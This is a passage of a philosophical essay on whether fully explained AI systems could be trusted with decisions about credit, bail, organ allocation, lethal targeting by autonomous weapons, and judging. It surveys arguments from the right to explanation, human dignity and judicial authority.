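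*y*ᵢ = β₀*x*ᵢ,₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ,₁ + … + β_K *x*ᵢ,K

where each *x* is a characteristic of the applicant, such as income, and each β is the weight the model gives it. A generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights. A specific explanation lists the ones with the largest products β*x* for this applicant. The length of an applicant's credit history might have only a moderate weight and still be decisive for someone whose history is unusually short. Kim and Routledge admit that neural networks are much harder to explain, and that even for a simple model a list of weights would be inadequate if the model had found an indirect way to discriminate against women.

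In this case, an explanation could help make delegation permissible by helping to complete the consent of the person concerned. But Kim and Routledge acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis when consent is unnecessary or there is a good reason to do without it. Courts jail defendants and armies attack targets without asking for their consent, so their argument from trust is more convincing for credit cards than for the gravest decisions. Lazar doubts the argument even for businesses. He thinks that consent carries moral weight only if people have a reasonable alternative, and that avoiding the digital world altogether is too great a burden to count as one.

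### Whether we need the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases no such right exists. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason (roughly, the idea that the state should act on reasons its citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that these rights are superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also think there is no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas.

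Because the full-explanation test supposes that we have explanations, it answers the objection that they are impossible to obtain, but not the objection that there are better ways to get what we want. If a bail system were biased against people from one district, an audit of its results would probably reveal this sooner than individual explanations would, because each defendant sees only his own case. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) also recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, arguing that much of what people want from explanations, including information about reasons, may be impossible to extract from such systems.

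Vredenburgh also draws on audits. US regulators have a rule of thumb that an employer may be discriminating if it hires people from a protected group at less than about 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The employer must then justify its hiring practice, so in this case the audit leads to a demand for an explanation.

Audits are worse at finding one-off mistakes. If a clerk records one man's missed hearings in another man's file, the system's overall statistics will still look fine. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think this happens too rarely to support a right. That seems wrong for imprisonment. A court's power to free people held unlawfully is worth having even if nearly all prisoners are held lawfully. Their argument is stronger when less is at stake, as with a rejected application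 for a store card.

They could also say that a prompt hearing before a judge would protect the man at least as well as an explanation. This may be true, but a person would then be deciding his case again, so the argument does not help anyone who wants to delegate the decision.

### Whether machines owe more than people do

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen defend the "symmetry thesis", which holds that there is no special moral reason for a right to explanation when a machine makes the decision. On their view, people have a general right to an explanation of any choice, whether made by a person or a machine, that they do not understand and that significantly affects their ability to deliberate about their own lives. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human institutions, such as the court that convicted Josef K. According to Kim and Routledge, one difference is that a surgeon can often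 describe an operation fairly completely beforehand, while a data company cannot say what its software will find.

If the symmetry thesis is correct, the right to explanation is not an objection to delegation as such. A court can use a fully explained system without violating that right, which a judge violates by refusing to give reasons.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that machines differ from people in a way that matters, because moral duties hold between beings who could change places. A bank employee who assesses a loan application could one day be the applicant, but software could not. They still think explanations are valuable, because an employee who understands a recommendation can adopt the reasons for it as her own or reject them. Without an explanation, she is merely the machine's instrument. On this view, explaining the system would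 not make it permissible to remove the employee from the decision.

One reply is that the applicant has a claim against the bank, whose staff could change places with her. The bank must still treat her fairly if it uses software. But no person would have considered her application and accepted the reasons for rejecting it. She might be entitled to have someone do that, but this would be more than a right to an explanation.

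John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposals for explainable AI apply a double standard. They support some right to explanation, but object to asking for a machine's inner workings when nobody asks for a judge's. People are often wrong about their own motives, and first impressions and hunches influence decisions about loans and parole. When people do give reasons, they usually give a few sentences about the factors that seemed most important. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask for something similar from machines. They worry that a stricter standard would keep good systems out of the areas that have most to gain from them. They criticise a House of Lords committee for being willing to accept less accurate systems in some areas in return for more transparency.

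Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh took the opposite view in 2022, arguing that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings. One possible reason is that a bad judge affects one courtroom, while a flaw in a widely used system affects every court that buys it. Another comes from Vredenburgh, who thinks explanations are easier to provide for algorithms than for people, and that we should therefore ask at least as much of algorithms. We are also more familiar with how people go wrong than with how algorithms do.

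Lazar answers the double-standard argument by arguing that institutions can explain their decisions without access to anyone's private thoughts. A court can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar defendants alike. It could give the same kind of explanation for a decision it made with software.

Zerilli and colleagues seem right that a defendant has little use for a description of a neural network's weights. But someone needs to check that the reasons he receives are the ones the system used. We go without this check for judges because we can't do it very well. If it became possible for machines, it would be odd to refuse to check them because judges are harder to inspect. A fully explained system would meet both the standard we apply to judges and the stricter one, so this dispute cannot give anyone a reason to reject it.

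### A bad reason, perfectly explained

Suppose a bail system jails a man because his brother was convicted of robbery. The man receives a complete and faithful explanation, and he understands that he would be at home if his brother had a clean record. Suppose also that people with convicted siblings miss court more often, and that the system's forecasts are as accurate as a judge's. Jailing him is still unjust, because he is losing his liberty for something another person did.

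The explanation helps him because he can now challenge the rule. But if the appeal court upholds the rule, he is still in jail for a bad reason, even though the state has respected his right to an explanation.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a transparent system that allocates donor organs on sensible medical grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Understanding this system would make people trust it less. They conclude from cases like this that people should want a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation.

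Babic and colleagues want officials to give the reasons that favour a decision, not the ones that motivated it. They compare this to an appeal in the US federal courts, where the appeal judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and do not try to discover what motivated the trial judge. Similarly, officials would have to show that a system distributes benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way. If officials can show this and the system is reliable, Babic and colleagues think we can trust it even if nobody can explain it, much as people take a painkiller that works for reasons scientists do not fully understand.

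This shows that an explanation does not make a decision just. But a justification may be inadequate without one. Suppose the man with the convicted brother had also threatened a witness, which the system ignored. Officials could truthfully say that there was a good reason to detain him. But the system did not detain him for that reason, and it would have detained him even if he had threatened nobody. Lazar similarly objects to relying on justification alone, because it can show that a decision was right, but people also need to know how officials reached it and whether they had the authority to make it.

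Babic and colleagues allow that someone might think a patient's race or religion should never affect an organ allocation, whatever the consequences. Whether race affected an allocation depends on how the system works. Sometimes the results alone can raise suspicion, as in one of their cases, where the first fifty places in a queue for organs go to white patients who are older and sicker than the fifty Black patients behind them. Other cases will be less obvious, like April's, where the hiring system relied on her college and zip code. To justify the organ system to someone who thinks race should never count, officials would need an explanation of it or some other way to check what it relies on.

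### People who cannot use an explanation

Most of these arguments assume that the person concerned can use an explanation. A farmer killed because a drone misidentified him as a fighter cannot, and neither can an unconscious patient who loses the last intensive-care bed and may never wake up.

An explanation might have helped the farmer before the strike. If he had known that the drone tended to classify men carrying long objects at dusk as fighters, he could have moved his pipes in the morning. Vredenburgh wants to protect this kind of planning. But an army that published this information would tell enemy fighters how to avoid the drone. It would also ask farmers to arrange their work around a foreign army's software, under a rule they had no part in making.

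After the strike, his family could claim an explanation partly in their own right, because the army has harmed them too. If Kim and Routledge are right that a genuine apology includes an explanation, the army cannot properly apologise to the family without one. The family could also claim an explanation on his behalf, because the army's records may list him as a fighter and an account of the mistake would clear his name.

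Lazar thinks an army should explain its use of AI, in a secure setting, to the representatives of the civilians it protects. He does not think it must explain itself to its adversaries. The farmer belongs to neither group. But Lazar also says that people whose freedom a system constrains are owed explanations, which presumably includes a civilian it kills. An independent investigator could receive the full explanation in confidence and tell the farmer's family what happened to him.

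The patient's case is easier in one respect, because someone can act for her while the decision can still be changed. Her relatives could ask why the other patient is getting the bed, and they might notice that her record is missing a recent test. If she has no relatives, the hospital could appoint an advocate, like the free experts Vredenburgh proposes. The relatives or advocate may have only minutes, so the hospital should explain its rule for allocating beds to the public well before an emergency, when the people it may apply to can still object. If the patient recovers, she can ask for an explanation herself.

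Babic and colleagues suggest another reason to explain a refusal of care: giving someone a morally sensible account can express respect for them even if it changes nothing. This might be a reason to speak to the patient's family, or to the patient if she wakes up, but it doesn't apply to the farmer.

A soldier's target is in the same position as the farmer. A sniper does not explain his decision to the person he shoots, who could not use the explanation to appeal anyway. So if it is worse for a drone to kill the farmer than for a soldier to do it, even when the drone's decision can be fully explained, the reason must be something other than the farmer's right to an explanation.

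## Killing and dignity: would a fully explained weapon still wrong its target?

We can object to the drone's killing of the farmer simply because it was a mistake. To test whether a machine wrongs a person just by deciding to kill him, we need a case in which it kills the right man. An enemy conscript is washing in a river and has left his rifle on the bank. The law of war allows his enemies to kill him because he is a soldier who has neither surrendered nor lost the ability to fight. The drone identifies him correctly, kills him, and harms nobody else. The army has a complete and faithful explanation of why it fired, and the commander who launched it is accountable for his death.

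Many people would still object to the drone, although they accept that soldiers may kill one another in war. Their objection, called the dignity objection, is that letting a machine decide to kill a person fails to respect that person, however good the decision. Its defenders disagree about what is disrespectful, and an explanation of the decision would affect some of their arguments more than others.

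### Deciding in advance

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns asks separately whether machines can choose targets as well as people do and whether they should. Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked states in 2013 to suspend work on autonomous weapons. He thinks no fully autonomous weapon should choose human targets, even if better targeting would save lives. He compares their use to torture, which human rights law forbids even where it might save lives.

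Heyns first argues that the right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is necessary in the circumstances. People who program or launch an autonomous weapon decide to kill before they know the circumstances. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where judges must sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. He also cites a German law that allowed the defence minister to order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, and Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because legislators had decided in advance that the state could kill a certain category of people.

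Both were published laws. A man given a mandatory death sentence knows that he received it because he met the criteria. If Heyns's comparison is a good one, the fault he finds in autonomous weapons does not depend on opacity, so a full explanation would not correct it.

The comparison covers two complaints, however. The first is about crude criteria. A mandatory sentence is objectionable partly because it ignores things that matter, such as the defendant's age or a threat against his family, and Heyns similarly complains that autonomous weapons respond to their surroundings in a generic way. An explanation could answer this complaint by showing that the drone took account of everything about the conscript that a conscientious soldier would have noticed. The second complaint is that no person considered him, and that would still be true. But the law of war doesn't require anyone to consider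 him as an individual. As Heyns acknowledges, commanders may target people because of their status, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat.

His second argument is that the weapon reduces the conscript to an object for destruction. The conscript cannot appeal to his enemy's humanity, or even hope that it will play a part. Heyns admits that few targets in modern war have a real chance to make such an appeal, but he thinks a small hope is worth preserving. He adds that autonomous weapons harm the dignity of the people in whose name the army kills, because those people lose the chance to make a moral choice and take responsibility for it.

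Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, replies that armies attack enemy soldiers as threats, not as objects, and that human troops do this as much as any machine would. That seems right about a man charging with a rifle, but it is less convincing about the conscript in the river, who threatens nobody at the moment.

An explanation would also help with Heyns's fear of a return to anonymous power. Since the Enlightenment, he writes, people have expected those who use power to give reasons for it, and rule by algorithm could end that expectation. If the army can say why the drone fired, and a commander answers for it, most of the reason for this fear is gone. Heyns's arguments about human deliberation and treating people as objects remain.

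Heyns's ban also leaves room for some autonomy, because he requires human deliberation somewhere in the process but not before every shot. He might allow a weapon that enters a building to kill one particular commander, if a person has chosen the target and the weapon strikes soon after launch. An explanation could matter in such cases, because an officer who knows how the weapon will behave inside that building is making a much more definite decision than one who doesn't. So Heyns might count more weapons as under meaningful human control if they were interpretable, but he would still reject full autonomy.

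### A decision that only a person may make

In 2012, Peter Asaro argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) summarises his argument that the law of war assumes combatants are human, because people have to interpret its rules in a way that nobody has to interpret the rules of chess. For example, under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection only if their actions do enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Asaro concludes that armies have a duty not to leave killing to unsupervised machines, and that states should write this duty into law. Heyns argues that nobody can delegate a power they don't have, and that people have no power to use lethal force without applying their minds.

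If we assume that the drone is accurate, we no longer have to worry that it will interpret the rules badly. Zając argues that a process that reliably agrees with human experts about the law cannot be arbitrary, because it must be responding to whatever is legally relevant.

An explanation does not weaken the separate claim about authority. A voter may not send a program to vote for her, even if everyone understands the program and it always picks the candidate she would have picked. Asaro needs to show that the power to kill in war is like the power to vote. The wording of the existing rules is weak evidence for this, since states may have written them for human combatants only because there were no others.

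The Catholic Church takes a similar view in *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. The document objects that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It also repeats Pope Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and the statement makes no exception for machines that people understand.

### Respect between enemies

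Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes more than Heyns does. He thinks autonomous weapons might be able to pick out lawful targets in some restricted settings, and asks what would be wrong with using them even there. He starts from a 1972 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that war is a relation between persons, and that hostile treatment of a person must be a response to something about that person. A soldier meets this condition if he shoots the conscript because he is an enemy soldier, but not if he shoots him to frighten his village. Sparrow infers that attackers must establish an "interpersonal relationship" (quoted in Madock, 2024, *Robot warfare*) with the people they attack, which a robot can't do.

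Sparrow himself concedes that this argument is strongest if we think of the robot as the killer. If the killers are the people who sent the robot, and the robot is only their means, their relation to the conscript may be the same as if they had used any other weapon. The argument then has to rely on convention. Sparrow thinks that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared understandings, and he takes the widespread revulsion at killer robots as a sign that people understand their use as disrespectful.

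*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) gives an example that helps explain the revulsion. A university wants to clear a derelict building of vermin that carry a deadly disease. Most of us would see nothing wrong with sending in a robot to find and kill them, and might prefer it to sending workers. An army that did the same to human beings would seem to express contempt for them, even if the robot were accurate and the deaths no more painful.

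A full explanation would weaken the stronger form of Sparrow's argument, which depends on opacity more directly than any other version of the dignity objection. He defines an autonomous weapon as one so complex that, even when it works perfectly, there is some uncertainty about whom it will attack and why. He wants to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, because we can explain what they do without supposing that they have reasons. A complete explanation of the drone would remove the uncertainty about why it attacks, and much of the uncertainty about whom. The drone would then seem less like a killer and more like a complicated means of killing that the commander chose.

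The argument from convention is less vulnerable. Spitting on a grave is an insult, and it wouldn't stop being one if we understood it better. But if people found explained weapons less repulsive than opaque ones, this argument would weaken too, because it rests only on people's repulsion.

Two replies apply whether or not anyone can explain the weapon. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow's paper of the same main title, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that the difference he sees between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. Zając argues that almost all modern combat lacks personal relationships between enemies. He also rejects the comparison with vermin, because a weapon that obeys the law of war stops attacking people who surrender, and nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender. An explanation could support this point by showing that the drone fired on the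 conscript only because he was an enemy soldier. That is the reason Nagel's condition requires, but someone who wants a relation between persons will say that a person must hold that reason.

### Killing for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, and a machine can only follow rules. The second is that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if it followed the correct rules, because it does not act for reasons at all.

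Purves and colleagues support the second objection with two imaginary soldiers. Both fight in a just war and obey all its rules. The first kills because he hates the enemy's race. The second is a sociopath who is unmoved by killing people. They think it would be wrong to deploy either soldier, and that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They treat this as a reason against such weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh.

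Interpretability bears on the first objection. Imagine two drones with the same record of sparing soldiers who surrender. An explanation shows that one recognises surrender, while the other reacts to bare heads because the surrendering soldiers in its training images had taken off their helmets. Only the first is tracking a morally relevant reason, which nobody could have known from their records. Neither drone follows rules written by a programmer. But if an explanation showed that a drone had learned to attend to the same things as a good judge of the situation, it would matter much less that nobody could write those things down.

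A full explanation hardly changes the second objection. The first drone holds fire for the right reason in the thin sense that Baum and colleagues propose, because information about surrender played the right part in producing its output. But the sociopath also holds fire when men surrender. He lacks any concern for them, and an explanation of the drone's computation would presumably confirm that the drone lacks it too.

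Zając thinks the conscript is not wronged by being killed by someone, or something, without that concern. In his view, we object to the sociopath because we could never be certain that he would keep to the rules, and we might have that certainty about a machine. A full explanation of how the machine works would strengthen this reply, since our confidence would no longer rest on its record alone. Zając thinks any remaining objection is about the sociopath's character and inner life. We would not tell him to stop defending his country because his motives were impure.

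The racist soldier is a harder case for Zając. The men he kills could reasonably complain that he killed them out of contempt, even if the killings were lawful. But a drone has no contempt for anyone, so the argument is least convincing when it moves from a soldier with a bad motive to a machine with no motive.

### The freedom to hold fire

The law of war allows a soldier to kill the conscript but does not require it. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, base two arguments on this. The first is that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, whether out of compassion, to make peace easier later, or for no reason they could name, and this restraint keeps the harm of war below what the law permits. A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would turn a permission to kill into an instruction, and the harm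 would rise to the legal maximum. They also argue that dignity involves a sense that outside forces have not wholly settled one's fate. Once the weapon is in use, neither the person who deployed it nor its target can reasonably believe that the target will be spared.

Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. He could have earned a medal by shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety.

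Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes a similar argument without appealing to dignity. The conscript has no right to be spared, but killing someone is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. A person can still decide against it at the last moment, while an autonomous weapon will carry out its programming. Leveringhaus thinks this is a real loss and only a large saving of lives could justify it.

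If the drone always fires on lawful targets, the conscript has no chance once it has seen him. Explaining the drone makes this clearer but does not change it. Shany and Shereshevsky also think that their arguments mostly do not apply to systems that recommend targets to a human operator, because the operator can decline, even with less than meaningful human control. A person who is free not to fire would therefore meet the objection even if the system were completely opaque, but an explanation without such a person would not.

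However, this is an objection to weapons that never hold back, and engineers might build one that does. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would then be weaker. If the drone spared soldiers while they were washing, interpretability would help to check that it did so because they were defenceless, and not because water confused its sensors. Shany and Shereshevsky doubt that anyone is planning such weapons, and they worry that a machine that imitated human restraint might also imitate revenge. An explanation could help to detect that too. One could still object that programmed mercy is not mercy because the designers settled it in advance, but this is Heyns's complaint about deciding in advance, which does not depend on how many people are spared.

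Zając considers the argument from mercy the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other arguments about autonomous weapons, but he does not think it is strong enough to justify a ban. He describes how the American general Ulysses Grant, as Richmond fell, declined to shell Confederate troops fleeing across a bridge, expecting to capture them soon. His men had to fight them again over the following week, while he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Grant could at least estimate the risk, but a private usually knows too little to do so. Zając concludes that when ordinary soldiers on the just side spare enemies who are still fighting, they probably do more harm than good on average.

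He makes an exception for children and others an army forces to fight. He cites an American unit that refused to consider killing a six-year-old the Taliban were using as a lookout. He replies that commanders could give the weapons special orders for such cases, and that a force with no soldiers of its own at risk could try harder to capture people alive.

His calculation is about the just side, though, and the other side will have these weapons too. Soldiers in an unjust war do fight, even though he says they shouldn't, and nothing is lost when they hold fire. The case for keeping soldiers who can refuse to shoot is much stronger if we don't know in advance who will own the drones.

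### Artillery, and soldiers who hate

Armies already kill people whom nobody has considered as individuals. Leveringhaus describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions and kills whoever happens to be there. A person who programs a drone to attack enemy combatants has likewise decided that combatants will die, and the machine only selects which ones. Leveringhaus does not see why this is worse than letting it depend on where a shell lands. He also mentions NATO's Kosovo bombing campaign, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed. He argues that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which is an argument for pacifism, or none of them do.

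A defender of dignity can distinguish some other weapons from autonomous ones. The artillery operator and the pilot act on current information, and either could refuse. Long-range missiles are less clear, since the target may have changed by the time they arrive, but a person still chose what to hit. Landmines are the hardest to distinguish, because they kill whoever steps on them, perhaps years later.

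But the defender does not have to distinguish them, because she can say that landmines wrong their victims too and that many states have banned them partly for that reason. A landmine is about as close as any real weapon comes to being fully explained, since everyone knows that pressure sets it off. If it still violates its victims' dignity, understanding how it works does not remove that wrong.

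Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons also offend against dignity and concludes that dignity is not the best argument for banning autonomous ones. She prefers to argue that they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. This is reasonable for a campaigner, but it gives up the only kind of argument that would still apply to a weapon that could reliably tell them apart.

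Another reply is that human soldiers often kill from fear or hatred. Heyns agrees that soldiers' compliance with the law of war is very poor, and that a robot could approach an unknown person and hold its fire until that person shot first, which a frightened soldier might not do. He answers that some people have no sense of the value of life, but machines by their nature can never have one. That difference would be little comfort to someone killed by a soldier who enjoyed killing.

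Purves and colleagues are more consistent, since they think it is wrong to deploy the racist soldier as well. A moral standard isn't mistaken just because armies often fall short of it. But Zając points out that people join armies for many reasons, including adventure, pay and comradeship, and that requiring good motives would exclude most of those who have fought well in just wars. A defender of dignity therefore needs to require something that ordinary soldiers have. The best candidate seems to be the ability to see that the target is a person and stop, which even a frightened or hateful soldier has to some degree. If so, the argument from right reasons gets much of its plausibility from the argument about holding fire.

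### What "dignity" means

Critics also complain that nobody has clearly defined dignity. Sharkey finds that some writers use the word for a worth that every human being has and cannot lose, while others use it for a standing that people can lose through humiliation. Some treat dignity as a right, and others as the basis of all rights. She reports that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects to people using "against human dignity" to mean "immoral" or to express disgust.

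Zając takes dignity to mean the inherent worth of human persons. He asks those who argue from dignity to name a specific wrong that the weapon does to a specific person. In his view, a combatant's worth entitles him only to the protections of the law of war, and a weapon that obeys that law provides them. His demand for a specific wrong is fair, but Heyns and Asaro do name one, which is killing a person without human deliberation. Zając does not think this is a wrong, and a definition of dignity cannot settle whether it is.

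Kahn accepts that autonomous weapons may violate dignity, but argues that dignity can still permit or even require their use. In Kahn's example, an officer in a just war has to capture an important position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while advanced autonomous weapons probably would not. Kahn distinguishes basic dignity, which concerns a person's most fundamental abilities to direct their own life, from non-basic dignity. Torture, enslavement and failing to protect civilians violate basic dignity, while expressing contempt for enemy combatants violates only non-basic dignity. Kahn proposes that whenever we have to choose between them, we must prevent violations of basic dignity first, so the officer should use the weapons. Kahn thinks this could be true even if disciplined soldiers were available, provided the weapons were better still at sparing civilians.

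The example is persuasive, but its force depends mostly on the ranking, which Kahn admits he states rather dogmatically. He puts contempt in the lower category because an attitude does not by itself stop anyone from directing their own life. Heyns could reply that killing a man as if he were an object is among the gravest ways of denying his worth. But the civilians in Kahn's example have dignity too, and a defender of dignity has to explain why the combatants' claim should prevail over theirs.

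### The ideal war

Madock argues that existing theories of what is wrong with autonomous weapons must be mistaken, because they would forbid such weapons even in the fairest and safest war imaginable. His argument against Sparrow's theory of respect goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a war in which both sides have agreed to use only autonomous weapons, in an area without civilians. They keep to the laws of war, both accept the result, and it does not bring a tyrant to power.
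2. No human being suffers or dies in this war, so it is permissible.
3. Fighting this war means deploying autonomous weapons.
4. According to the theory of respect, deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible, because they cannot respect enemy combatants.
5. So if the theory is true, the war is both permissible and impermissible, which is a contradiction.

Madock thinks we should resolve the contradiction by giving up the theory. He uses the same argument against Purves and colleagues, with "cannot act for the right reasons" in the fourth step. He argues that philosophers have not yet found what makes autonomous weapons wrong, if they are wrong. He does not recommend deploying these weapons, and he compares the ideal war to a duel in which each nation sends a champion.

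The fourth step misdescribes the theories. Sparrow's argument is about what attackers owe the people they attack, and in the ideal war they attack only machines. Purves and colleagues object to machines making decisions about life and death, but nobody's life depends on the machines' decisions in that war. Heyns says he is discussing only force against human beings. All of them can consistently approve of the ideal war.

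In a more difficult case, one side still has human soldiers, and the other side's drones kill only lawful combatants, kill fewer of them than any human army would, and never harm a civilian. Most of the dignity arguments still count against using the drones. Madock believes that minimising human harm and suffering matters most in any armed conflict. If he is right, a theory that forbids this war in favour of a bloodier one is mistaken.

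A defender of dignity who wants an absolute ban must therefore deny that the least harmful way of fighting is always permissible. She must hold that an attack on the conscript can be wrong because a machine decided on it, even if an equally accurate and equally painful attack would be permissible had a person decided on it. She must also hold either that firing a shell at unseen soldiers is morally different from sending the drone, or that firing the shell is wrong too. And unless she relies on the stronger form of Sparrow's argument, she must hold that understanding the drone does not change what it does to the conscript.

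This position is coherent, since people who oppose torture in all circumstances already accept that some ways of saving lives are wrong. But refusing to use these weapons could mean many more deaths, and of the writers who object to them, Heyns is the clearest that he would accept that. Purves and colleagues, Leveringhaus, and Shany and Shereshevsky all allow that enough saved lives could outweigh their objections. Interpretability could matter indirectly to these writers, because an army that understood its drones would have better grounds for claiming that they would save those lives.

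## Judges and doctors: is a human decision owed even when the machine's is explained?

The idea that some decisions belong to people, however well a machine might make them, is older than modern machine learning. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot whose most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He thought people should still not give them such tasks, because computers would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

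Opacity was at most part of Weizenbaum's worry. In 1972 he complained that nobody is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis on which to challenge it. But *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) also quotes his view that even huge computer systems can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. So he could imagine a computer judge that people understood, and he still didn't want one. One of his reasons was that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. That reason would lapse if someone learned how, but *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) restates a more permanent one, that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs.

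McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had reviewed the book harshly. He saw no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a computer's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) responded that a treatment that destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. He asked whether it was immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment if the usual medical precautions were taken in testing it for efficacy and side effects. As for alienness, he pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind can develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

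That comparison is weak, since deaf-blind people have human bodies and grow up in human families. The question about testing is better, because a trial could show whether computer therapy makes patients think of themselves as objects. But neither man's position depends on the program being opaque. Weizenbaum's patient could understand the program perfectly and still feel like an object, and McCarthy was asking for trials rather than explanations.

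Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, complains that Weizenbaum never made clear whether the "bases" he finds unacceptable for a computer's decisions are its inner workings or the justifications it could give. Moor thinks Weizenbaum failed to show that people must always reject either. A computer may be very good at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never has one.

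Moor would judge a computer's competence by its performance, but the kind of performance that matters depends on the decision. If a gambler routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't say how. Nobody can draw up a similar record of a professor's correct and incorrect grades, so we have to look at the professor's reasons. A bail forecast is more like the horse race, because a released defendant either comes to court or doesn't. The length of a sentence is more like the grade, so we have to look at the reasons for it.

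The full-explanation test assumes a system of known accuracy, which is a problem for sentencing. People disagree about how many years a burglar deserves, and no later event will settle it, so a sentencing system can't build up a record of correct decisions. Its justifications would have to provide the grounds for trusting it that a record provides for the bail forecast.

### Judging a judge by its opinions

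Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues roughly that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and its owners can protect it from hacking. This holds even if no human judgement lies behind its opinions, because Volokh sees little reason to prefer judges who demonstrably do worse work. A panel of humans would compare the opinions. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) calls this the legal version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's.

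An opaque system could pass this test, because the panel reads only the opinions. This is a weakness, since a good advocate can write a persuasive opinion for either side, and software good enough to win the competition presumably could too. If it favoured landlords over tenants in close cases and defended each decision persuasively, a panel that read the opinions one at a time might never notice. An audit of the results might reveal the pattern, and a faithful explanation would show whether the stated reasons affected who won. Human judges can also give reasons that did not decide the case, but nobody can check them as thoroughly. Interpretability would therefore make Volokh's proposal safer, although he does not require it.

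In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democracy in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this arrangement. Judge.AI can also give advisory opinions, so citizens could ask it whether something was legal before doing it. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interest in planning their lives around the rules, and advisory opinions would serve that interest even if nobody knew how the model worked.

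Many judges would say that this leaves out most of their job. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, holds that judging involves empathy and moral and emotional response, and cannot be "reduced to mere analytical logic", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He may well be right, but a written judgment is unlikely to record the judge's emotional response, which makes it harder to argue that human judges are preferable because they can explain themselves.

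Cox states this difficulty more exactly in *Hardwiring Hercules?*. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge, who has unlimited skill and patience. Real judges are often unsure which principles are right, a condition Cox calls normative uncertainty. If they respond to it rationally, they will have trouble giving the kind of explanation people demand of machines. For example, a judge torn between two theories of punishment might settle on a sentence that neither theory recommends.

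Cox also thinks normative uncertainty counts against machines. The usual ways of automating a decision require designers to fix in advance much that should stay open, including what counts as a better decision. Explanation doesn't remove this objection, since it would only show the defendant what the designers had fixed. Textualists may reply that statutes are supposed to fix things in advance. But a judge applying a statute can notice and point out that its drafters never thought of a case like this one.

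### Giving reasons and having them read out

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an argument by a Brazilian lawyer, Northon Salomão De Oliveira, that giving reasons is part of judicial power itself and not only evidence that a court decided well. On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply one, however accurate they are overall, because they produce correlations and not reasons about the case. De Oliveira would let software support judges but not replace them, and his test is whether reasoning written by a human still decides the case in law.

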